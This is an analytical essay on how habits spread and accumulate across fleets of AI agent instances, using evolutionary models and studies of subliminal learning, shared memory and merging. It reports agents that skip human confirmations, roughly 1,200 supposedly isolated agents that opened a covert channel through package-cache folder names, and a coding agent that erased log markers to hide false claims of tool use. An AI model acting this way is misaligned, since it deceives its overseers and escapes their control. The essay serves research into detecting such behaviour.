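Office instances that share a checkpoint have the same weights and probably the same system prompt, which are the conditions under which ordinary subliminal learning works best. If the company trains them with adapters, as many companies do because it is cheap, even the limits that Nief and colleagues found offer little protection.

Suppose the company wants to teach every instance to write invoices as quickly as the ten do. It collects the ten's records, deletes everything about confirmations and trains an adapter on the rest. The experiments suggest that the other instances could still pick up the ten's habit of skipping confirmations, even though the company meant to pass on only their speed.

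Drawing the records from all 100 instances would weaken the effect. In the small-step approximation, the student's change depends on the average of its teachers' differences from the original. If the ten all differ by Δ and the other ninety don't differ, the average is 0.1Δ, and the shift towards skipping is a tenth as large. Selecting only the fastest instances' records would restore the full effect.

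Transfer is likely to be weaker in practice than in the experiments, where the teachers usually had one strong, simple trait, such as an obsession with an animal. A habit of skipping confirmations appears only in certain situations and may not correspond to any single steering vector. Real training data also varies more than lists of numbers, which could hide the signal but could also help it reach other models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin, but can occur between other models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

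An AI that only grades the work of others might also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a judge with a hidden trait score a student's answers, and trained the student to earn higher scores. The student acquired the trait even though it trained only on its own writing and never saw the judge's. If the company made one of the ten instances the grader for new ones, deleting that instance's notes and messages might not stop the habit from spreading.

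Scrambling the data is not a reliable defence either. Cloud and colleagues had found that the order of the numbers carried most of the signal, but Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models. A method that removes the signal from one model's data may therefore fail on another's.

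### Chains of rewritten text

Subliminal learning requires training, but instances can also influence one another through text they read and rewrite. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1930s with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next retells that version, and so on.

When language models retell a story in a chain, they keep some kinds of content better than others, much as people do. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, gave stories from earlier studies of people to an early version of ChatGPT. It tended to keep negative, threatening and social information, along with details that fit gender stereotypes. If instances working in an office rewrite one another's notes, a warning about a supplier's fraud might survive longer than a duller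 but more useful detail about its invoices.

Perez and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, asked whether chains that start from different texts end up with similar ones. They tracked properties such as length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity, and found that texts often moved towards particular values. This tendency was stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that errors also build up when models repeatedly translate a text, and that tighter instructions reduce these errors.

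A simple model shows what this means for inheritance. Let z be some property of a text, such as how strongly it recommends asking for confirmation, and let m be the value that the model's rewrites tend towards. If each rewrite keeps a fraction b of the difference from m, then

z′ = m + b(z − m)

where z′ is the value after the rewrite. The slope b is Godfrey-Smith's measure of heritability for one step, and over n steps it becomes bⁿ. If b is 0.7, only about 3% of any initial difference between two texts remains after ten rewrites. Both texts have moved close to m, so the chain has removed the variation between them and changed their average at the same time.

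How a company maintains its notes can therefore matter as much as who writes them. If each instance rewrites the whole file, an unusual lesson will probably fade, and the file will drift towards whatever the model tends to write. If each instance only adds lines, b stays at 1 for the existing text, and one instance's bad lesson can last indefinitely. These experiments used old models and measured changes in the text, but didn't test whether the next reader acted differently.

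### Shared memory

People give groups of agents shared memory so that one agent can use what another has found. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's account of a system that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones, reaching a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

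The same sharing can spread habits that nobody has checked. Lin and colleagues tested Hermes, a self-updating agent whose Curator component merges skills from several agents. They found that the Curator checks whether a skill's code has the right form, but not whether the skill is safe. A payment function that never asks for confirmation could pass this check and spread to agents that had always asked for it.

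Systems also differ in what they store in shared memory, which affects what other agents learn from it. Hermes saves raw records of past conversations, which later agents inherit. OpenClaw, the other agent in the study, removes sensitive details and keeps general patterns from its tasks. This loses information, including the reasons for an unusual decision, but leaves fewer accidental details for other agents to copy. Neither system lets old memories expire, so a lesson may still affect agents long after it has become wrong.

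### Whether agent evolution is Lamarckian

Lin and colleagues conclude from such systems that agent evolution is Lamarckian, because descendants directly inherit what earlier agents experienced. They add that a harmful lesson can spread this way without needing selection to preserve it.

That fairly describes what some systems can do, but not AI agents in general. The survey covers only agents that choose their own changes and keep them between sessions, so it would exclude an office instance that starts fresh each morning. The claim therefore follows partly from which systems the survey includes.

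"Descendants" is also a loose word here. In their comparison with biology, Lin and colleagues note that an approved change typically updates an agent in place and does not create a fork. An instance that edits its notes on Monday and reads them on Tuesday has remembered something, as a person might. Inheritance begins when other instances start from the edited notes. When an instance takes a skill from a library that unrelated agents wrote, it acquires the skill from outside its line of descent, which was not part of Lamarck's theory.

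Later agents may inherit an experience indirectly, as a summary or a rule drawn from it, or they may receive a record and never use it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts stored experience as part of an agent's evolution only if the agent uses it again later. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026), which describes a prototype that revises its own goals and code, reports limits in how well behaviour was inherited and how stable it was.

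It makes more sense to ask how Lamarckian a system is. In Lo and Zhao's model, each generation closes a fraction λ of the gap between its inherited behaviour, f, and the best behaviour for its environment, p:

f′ = f + λ(p − f)

where f′ is the behaviour that the next generation inherits. The value of λ combines how much individuals learn with how faithfully they pass it on. Suppose they learn enough to close 80% of the gap but pass on only half of this improvement, so that λ is 0.4. After five generations, about 8% of the original gap remains. If they passed on everything, λ would be 0.8 and only about 0.03% would remain. If they passed on nothing, the gap would never shrink.

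Most systems with shared memory probably pass on more of what an instance has learned than a fresh start would, but less than a full fork would, and the amount may differ from one habit to another.

### The July 2026 message board

The largest documented case of agents teaching one another without permission took place during the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

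The agents could all install software from the same internal package repository. They discovered that they could leave messages by creating folders in its cache, because other agents could see the folders' names. One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over 1,000 messages. At first many messages were questions and requests for help, but later the agents mostly shared information and ideas.

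One exchange resembled inheritance. A second agent with the same task as the founder found the board about ten hours after it began. The founder gave this agent a dossier of its unfinished research, and the agent became the founder's designated successor and later assigned work to hundreds of other agents. The successor was a separate run that OpenAI had not forked from the founder, and it received the part of the founder's experience that the founder had written down.

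The agents also developed shared conventions, such as using HOLD, VETO and STOP to coordinate. An agent that arrived late could learn these from the board. OpenAI was running several different models in these tests, so the messages probably passed between models too. Any model that understands a written message can learn from it, which isn't true of the lists of numbers in subliminal learning.

None of this shows that the agents acquired a lasting trait. Many runs ended early on 12 July, and activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. METR reports no habit or goal that an agent kept after its run ended, or that a later model picked up from the board. METR's investigation covered activity only until 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, so METR can't rule out effects outside that period. Later agents could have inherited what these agents had learned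 only if someone had left the messages where new agents could read them, or trained a model on the records.

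## Whether inherited learning can build up under selection

For inherited learning to build up, each generation of instances has to keep most of what earlier ones gained and add to it. After enough generations, the instances would behave in ways that none of them would have learned in a single working life. Inheriting a habit is not enough for this, because the habit might spread to a quarter of the population and stop there, or vanish when the company moves to a new model.

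### The office example in numbers

Ten of the 100 office instances skip confirmations. They finish more tasks, so the company makes three copies of each of them and one copy of each of the other 90, then shuts down the originals. Of the 120 new instances, 30 are copies of the ten that skip confirmations.

If all 30 keep the habit, its share rises from 10% to 25%. If half keep it, 15 of the 120 skip, or 12.5%. If the company starts every new instance fresh, none of them skips on its first day.

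The Price equation separates what the company's choice of instances contributed from what the copies lost. The average number of copies per instance, w̄, is 1.2. The covariance between copies and habit is 0.1 × 3 − 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, and dividing by 1.2 gives a selection term of 0.15. Now let h be the fraction of the 30 copies that keep the habit. These copies make up a quarter of the new population and fall short of their parents by 1 − h on average, so the transmission term is −0.25(1 − h). Together,

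Δz̄ = 0.15 − 0.25(1 − h) = 0.25h − 0.10

The habit therefore spreads only if more than 40% of its carriers' copies keep it.

| Copies of the ten that keep the habit | Selection (percentage points) | Transmission (percentage points) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +15 | 0 | 25% |
| Half | +15 | −12.5 | 12.5% |
| 40% | +15 | −15 | 10% |
| None | +15 | −25 | 0% |

If the company repeats this policy, the share p changes in each round to

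p′ = 3hp/(1 + 2p)

If every copy inherits the habit, its share rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% in four rounds. If half the copies lose it, its share rises slowly towards 25% and levels off. As skipping becomes common, skippers increasingly compete with one another to be copied, and at 25% their remaining advantage is just enough to offset the copies that lose the habit.

Making three copies of a favoured instance is strong selection. If the company made only 10% more copies of the instances that skip, about 92% of those copies would have to keep the habit for it to spread beyond an initial 10% of instances. Weak selection can therefore build up a learned habit only when inheritance is nearly perfect, as it is with full forks.

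*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses the Price equation to derive a related result by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If the trait is fitness and offspring are exactly like their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. In the office, the variance is 0.36 and the average is 1.2 copies per instance, so the average rises by 0.3 to 1.5, provided that the company keeps the same preferences. The rise is not guaranteed when offspring differ from their parents.

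### Telling relearning from inheritance

Now suppose that any new instance without the habit has a 10% chance of learning it on the job before the next round of copying. If a company uses only fresh starts, about 10% of its instances will skip confirmations in every round. If the work changed so that 25% learned the habit, the share would match the result of full inheritance in the first row of the table.

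The two cases differ in which instances skip. With fresh starts, 10% of the ten's successors skip, the same share as among everyone else's. With full inheritance, all of the ten's copies skip, compared with 10% of the others. If r is the chance of learning the habit on the job, the difference between the two groups is h(1 − r). When h is one half, 55% of the ten's copies skip, so the difference is 45 percentage points.

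This comparison works only if the company assigns jobs at random. If it gives each new instance its predecessor's job, and instances learn skipping from something about that job, then even instances that start fresh will resemble their predecessors.

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram ran a population of 1,000 small neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy its own genotype, a 100-bit string that specifies its layers and training settings. Relearning and inheritance are easy to tell apart in this population because offspring received the copied bits, including any errors, but none of the learned weights.

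Every generation therefore learned to read digits from scratch. The designs and settings evolved, including the setting that divides training between reading digits and copying the genotype, so the mutation rate could evolve too. All heritable variation came from copying errors. The population had a single ancestor, so a machine that restored every genotype to the ancestor's version would have stopped evolution completely. Restoring a checkpoint wouldn't completely stop evolution in AI instances that also pass on notes.

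A habit that each generation of copies has to relearn can do a lot of damage, but it can't build up from one generation to the next, because every copy starts from the same point and has only its own working life to develop the habit.

### How fast a population adapts

Lo and Zhao model build-up as recovery from a change in the environment. A lineage grows fastest when f, the fraction of its members that choose action a, equals p, the probability that the environment rewards a. Lo and Zhao call the growth lost at any other f "growth regret", and prove that it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. Context distillation also uses this measure. When f is close to p, halving the gap between them cuts the regret to about a quarter.

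In their numerical example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and everyone else still has an f of 0.4. The regret of the old behaviour is

0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

so the majority typically grows about 8% less per generation than the rare lineage. Let q be the rare lineage's share. The population's average behaviour then misses the best one by

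(1 − q)(0.6 − f)

Selection reduces the first factor, because the rare lineage grows faster. Learning reduces the second, because it changes how everyone else behaves.

Under Darwinian evolution, with f fixed, the population takes about 145 generations to reduce its regret to 1% of the starting value. The rare lineage needs around 114 of those generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

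Under Lamarckian evolution, inherited learning also closes a fraction λ of the majority's remaining gap each generation. With λ at 10%, the population needs about 22 generations, and it would need about as many if no member had the best behaviour at the start.

Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. Each generation produces variants of its behaviour, and each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half in this example. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The population needs 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. Further variants add little, because even the best can close only half of the gap.

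This order doesn't hold for every λ. In the long run, selection alone multiplies the gap by about e^(−Δ) per generation, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour, while learning multiplies it by 1 − λ. Inherited learning is therefore faster in the long run when

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

which is about 7.8% here. Search always adds to the speed of learning, so under this condition agent-directed evolution is fastest, Lamarckian evolution comes next and Darwinian evolution is slowest. The same order holds for the average time to reach a target, if the target is strict enough.

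Slow inherited learning can be worse than none. With λ at 1%, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one. The majority improves just enough to stop the rare lineage from replacing it, but takes a long time to become as good as that lineage.

The example also shows that the change from inherited learning comes from transmission, in the Price equation's sense, rather than from selection. Selection has less to act on as the lineages become more alike, and Lo and Zhao find that the long-run speed of Lamarckian evolution depends only on λ.

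### Learning towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's last theorem covers an evaluator with the wrong target. If the best f is still 0.6 but the evaluator and the learning both use 0.7 as the target, the learning lineage ends up at 0.7, with a permanent regret of about 0.023. By the evaluator's measure, it still improves exactly as fast as it would with the right target.

Selection can eventually correct this, because the rare lineage that stayed at 0.6 keeps a small advantage. With that advantage, it would take about 400 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Correction is slower when the wrong target is closer to the right one.

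The theorem assumes that such a lineage exists. If a company starts every instance from one checkpoint and trains them all towards the same wrong target, there may be no such lineage, and selection would have nothing better to favour. Somebody outside the population would then have to notice the mistake.

Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code. The developers used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

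The model leaves out several things. It has no mutation, so new behaviour can come only from learning or search. λ, the reach of each variant, the number of variants and the evaluator's target all stay fixed, whereas an AI that improves itself might also get better at improving. Lineages don't learn from one another. Behaviour is a single number that moves towards a fixed best value, so the model can't show whether one inherited skill makes another possible. The model gives good reason to expect inherited learning to be fast, but little evidence of how far it could go.

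### AIs that design their successors

Harris's model allows for open-ended change. Each AI is a program that designs other programs. People decide how much computing power its descendants get, and that allocation is its fitness. The possible designs form an infinite branching tree, because a program never produces one of its own ancestors. The programs determine what they design, so people control only which designs run.

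Selection in this model favours programs whose descendants do well for a long time. Harris measures this with a lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose program A triples in the first generation but its descendants only replace themselves, while program B and its descendants always multiply by 1.5. A's line has an exponent of 1 and B's has 1.5. B's line is slightly larger than A's after three generations and about 19 times larger after ten.

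Even if people control which programs run, fitness may not rise. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is slightly worse, people have nothing better to choose and fitness can fall towards zero.

In another example, selection raises fitness even though the programs have no skill at designing successors. The first program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better successor or a worse one. The first step changes fitness by one half, the next by a quarter, and so on, so the first two designs have fitness 1.5 and 0.5. Descendants of the better design make up 75% of the population in the next generation and 90% in the one after that. Only they can get close to a fitness of 2, and the other line dies out.

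Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest value the programs can reach if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only makes copies of itself. The locked copies preserve each improvement while other descendants explore. It isn't enough merely for some offspring to be at least as fit as their parent, because average fitness can then keep going up and down.

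In Harris's model, exact copying makes the gains permanent. Earlier arguments treated it as a way to prevent evolution, but Harris's population also keeps producing new designs, and exact copies preserve whichever of them did best. A company would be doing something similar if it kept forking its most successful instance while other instances went on learning.

The same result applies to unwanted traits. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of real capability and skill at deceiving the people who evaluate them. If programs can improve either one independently, and the locking condition holds, both reach their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 5 and deception up to 2, the population's fitness ends up near 7.

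Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the reward for fooling people. He accepts that AIs could still score well without doing what the test was meant to measure, as the agent that removed the log markers did.

The deception result depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If evaluators punished deception when they caught it, fitness would no longer be a simple sum. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, responses to what other AIs or people do, and merging or partial reuse of earlier systems, all of which occur in real fleets. His programs inherit designs, so the model applies to learned habits only if an instance's notes or weights count as part of its design.

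### Simulations with and without inherited learning

Researchers have compared inherited and uninherited learning in simulations for decades. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) describes conflicting results among the older studies. In a 1999 study by Sasaki and Tokoro, neural networks had to learn which food was poisonous, and the poisonous food could change. Networks that inherited less of their parents' learning coped better. Paenke and colleagues found in 2007 that inherited learning lost its advantage when the environment changed quickly. Later studies of simulated robots mostly found that inheriting learning helped, though the early ones used environments that stayed the same.

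Luo, Miras and colleagues found in *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) that inherited learning helped newborn robots perform better because their inherited controllers suited their bodies better. In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024), they found that inherited learning also helped when the environment changed.

De Bruin and colleagues think that the older studies disagree because they varied different things. In their own simulations, the bodies of soft robots evolved while each robot learned to control its body. With inheritance, a robot began by trying the controls that had worked best for its parent. Inheritance was worse than starting without the parent's learning only when the new environment required the opposite behaviour and the robots couldn't tell that it had changed. In one such environment, the direction the robots had to travel reversed every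 generation. When the researchers added a sensor that showed the direction, inherited learning helped again.

An AI instance doing office work might inherit a habit of skipping confirmations from an earlier job where mistakes do little harm. If it can tell that its new job is different, it may be able to apply the habit only where it fits. If not, it would do better to start without inherited learning.

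*Genes in Intelligent Agents* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest build-up in these simulations. The researchers trained 50 simulated four-legged robots per generation to cross obstacles, and let the better ones pass on parts of their neural networks, for 100 generations. Newborns that inherited parts from the 90th generation outperformed robots that had been learning from scratch for half their lives. Parts from later generations generally gave newborns a better start than parts from earlier ones, so the gains accumulated.

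Inheriting the last two layers of the network that controlled their movements helped the robots a lot, but inheriting layers from the network that evaluated their situation made almost no difference. Robots that started with a complete pre-trained network did well at first on new obstacles, but later fell behind those that inherited only two layers. On two kinds of obstacle, the robots with the complete network did worse than robots that started from scratch.

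In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) looked more closely at how to measure the benefit. Their simulated individuals live on a grid, where they rest, harvest food or divide, and learn which action benefits them in each situation. Offspring can inherit part of what a parent learned. In the comparison runs, offspring inherited changes of the same size in the same situations, but the researchers randomised which actions those changes favoured. A parent that had learned to harvest might pass on a preference for resting.

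With real inheritance, the population filled at least 95% of the grid in all 20 runs, after an average of 2,290 rounds. With randomised changes, it did so in 18 of 20 runs, after an average of 7,160 rounds, counting each failure as 20,000. Inherited learning was clearly faster, but nearly all the populations reached 95% without it. Of two cruder kinds of random change, one succeeded in two runs and the other in none, partly because they wasted changes on situations that can't occur. Using only those comparisons would have greatly overestimated what inheritance contributed.

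Wu and colleagues then erased newborns' inherited preferences and changed nothing else, and the number of successful runs fell from 20 to 6. Making the newborns learn faster made up for much of the loss, so a large part of the benefit of inheritance was probably having less to relearn. That head start is a weaker effect than the build-up that Feng and colleagues saw.

These simulated creatures are far simpler than language models. *EvoPool* (2026) tested language-model agents that write and improve rules for labelling text, and found no benefit from inherited memory. In one test, on descriptions of how chemicals affect proteins, agents that started from scratch in every generation scored 0.583 out of 1. Agents given a short note of lessons scored 0.569, and agents given a fuller memory scored 0.543.

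The differences are small and come from one dataset and one small model, GPT-4o mini. Every generation, including the fresh agents, also received the pool of rules that earlier ones had written, so learning still built up in the rules. The result suggests that a good shared pool of rules can make the agents' own memories unnecessary, or even a distraction.

### Short lineages and uniform learning

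Short lineages leave little time for anything to build up. If one office instance in 100 has a new shortcut, and the company copies it and its descendants at three times the rate of the others, the shortcut takes six rounds to reach 88% of instances, even with full inheritance. If the company goes back to the original checkpoint every three rounds, the shortcut never gets beyond about 21%. A second improvement that depends on the first has even less time to spread.

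A new base model also ends many lineages, because an adapter trained for the old weights usually won't work with the new ones. Notes and code can survive the change because a different model can read them. A company's memory files could therefore be much older than any model that uses them, which could make them a better place for learning to build up.

When all instances learn the same thing, there is no variation for selection to act on. With the company's threefold preference and full inheritance, selection raises the share of instances that skip confirmations by 25 percentage points when half already do, by about 6 when 90% do, and not at all when all of them do. The instances still keep the habit, and they can all go on to learn the same new one.

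### Merging as blending inheritance

Merging copies' weights reduces the variation among them. Biologists worried about a similar loss before they understood genes, because many nineteenth-century naturalists thought that offspring were a blend of their parents, as mixing black and white paint gives grey. If each offspring's trait is the average of two unrelated parents' values, the variance halves every generation, and less than a thousandth of it is left after ten generations unless something creates new differences.

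Merging more copies makes this faster. Suppose that n copies have independently learned values of some trait, each with variance σ². The variance of their average is

(1/n²) × nσ² = σ²/n

If the company merges its 100 instances in groups of ten and each merged model has its group's average trait value, the variance between the ten merged models is a tenth of the variance between the original instances. If it merges all 100 into one model, every new instance starts the same, so no variance is left. Real merges may differ from this, since averaging weights doesn't reliably average behaviour.

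The 1/n rule also assumes that the copies learned independently. If their values have a correlation of c, the variance of the average is σ²(c + (1 − c)/n). With c at 0.3 and ten copies, 37% of the variance remains instead of 10%. Merging dilutes what individual copies happened to learn but keeps what they learned in common, so a shortcut that every copy learned from the work would survive.

Selection can also work through merging if the company merges only its fastest instances. Their common habits then pass to every new instance at once, which shifts the population's average. The new instances start out the same, so selection can't act again until they have learned different things.

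Notes and code can be inherited without blending. A company that combines two skill libraries can keep every function from both, much as an animal can inherit whole genes from each parent. Lin and colleagues describe memory in self-updating agents as passing to descendants "without recombination or dilution", so that after n generations an agent may carry traces of n different groups of users. This is true if each agent passes on its whole memory. If agents can also combine libraries, they can bring together useful skills discovered in different lineages, which should make it easier for learning to build up than under blending or simple copying.

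### What to measure on a real fleet

To find out whether learning is building up, a company would need to record the source of each instance's weights, adapter, notes and agent code, and test every new instance before it does any work. The tests should stay the same across generations and cover oversight as well as speed. For example, they could measure how often an instance asks for confirmation in jobs unlike its parent's.

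The company could divide its instances into separate groups that start from the same checkpoint. In some groups, it would copy the fastest instances. In the others, it would make the same number of copies but choose the parents by lottery. Both kinds of group would accumulate experience for the same length of time, so if habits changed equally in both, learning would be responsible. If habits changed more in the groups where the company copied the fastest instances, selection would explain the difference.

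Another set of groups should use only fresh starts, with jobs assigned at random, so the company can measure how much the instances relearn by themselves. For notes, the company could also copy the method of Wu and colleagues by giving some new instances notes matched in length and subject but with the advice changed at random. Without these altered notes, it might mistake the effect of having any notes for the effect of inheriting useful ones.

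Each group counts as one observation, whatever its size, because instances with a common ancestor aren't independent. Wu and colleagues count each run as one observation and use 20 runs per condition. A company that ran one large fleet for a year would have only one observation, even if it collected a lot of data.

A single rise in skipping from 10% to 25% would show that selection can spread a habit. If learning were building up, newborns would differ more from the original checkpoint in each generation, eventually by more than any instance started fresh changes over a full working life. The company could then remove an early lesson from some newborns. If later skills stopped working without it, they were built on what earlier instances had learned.
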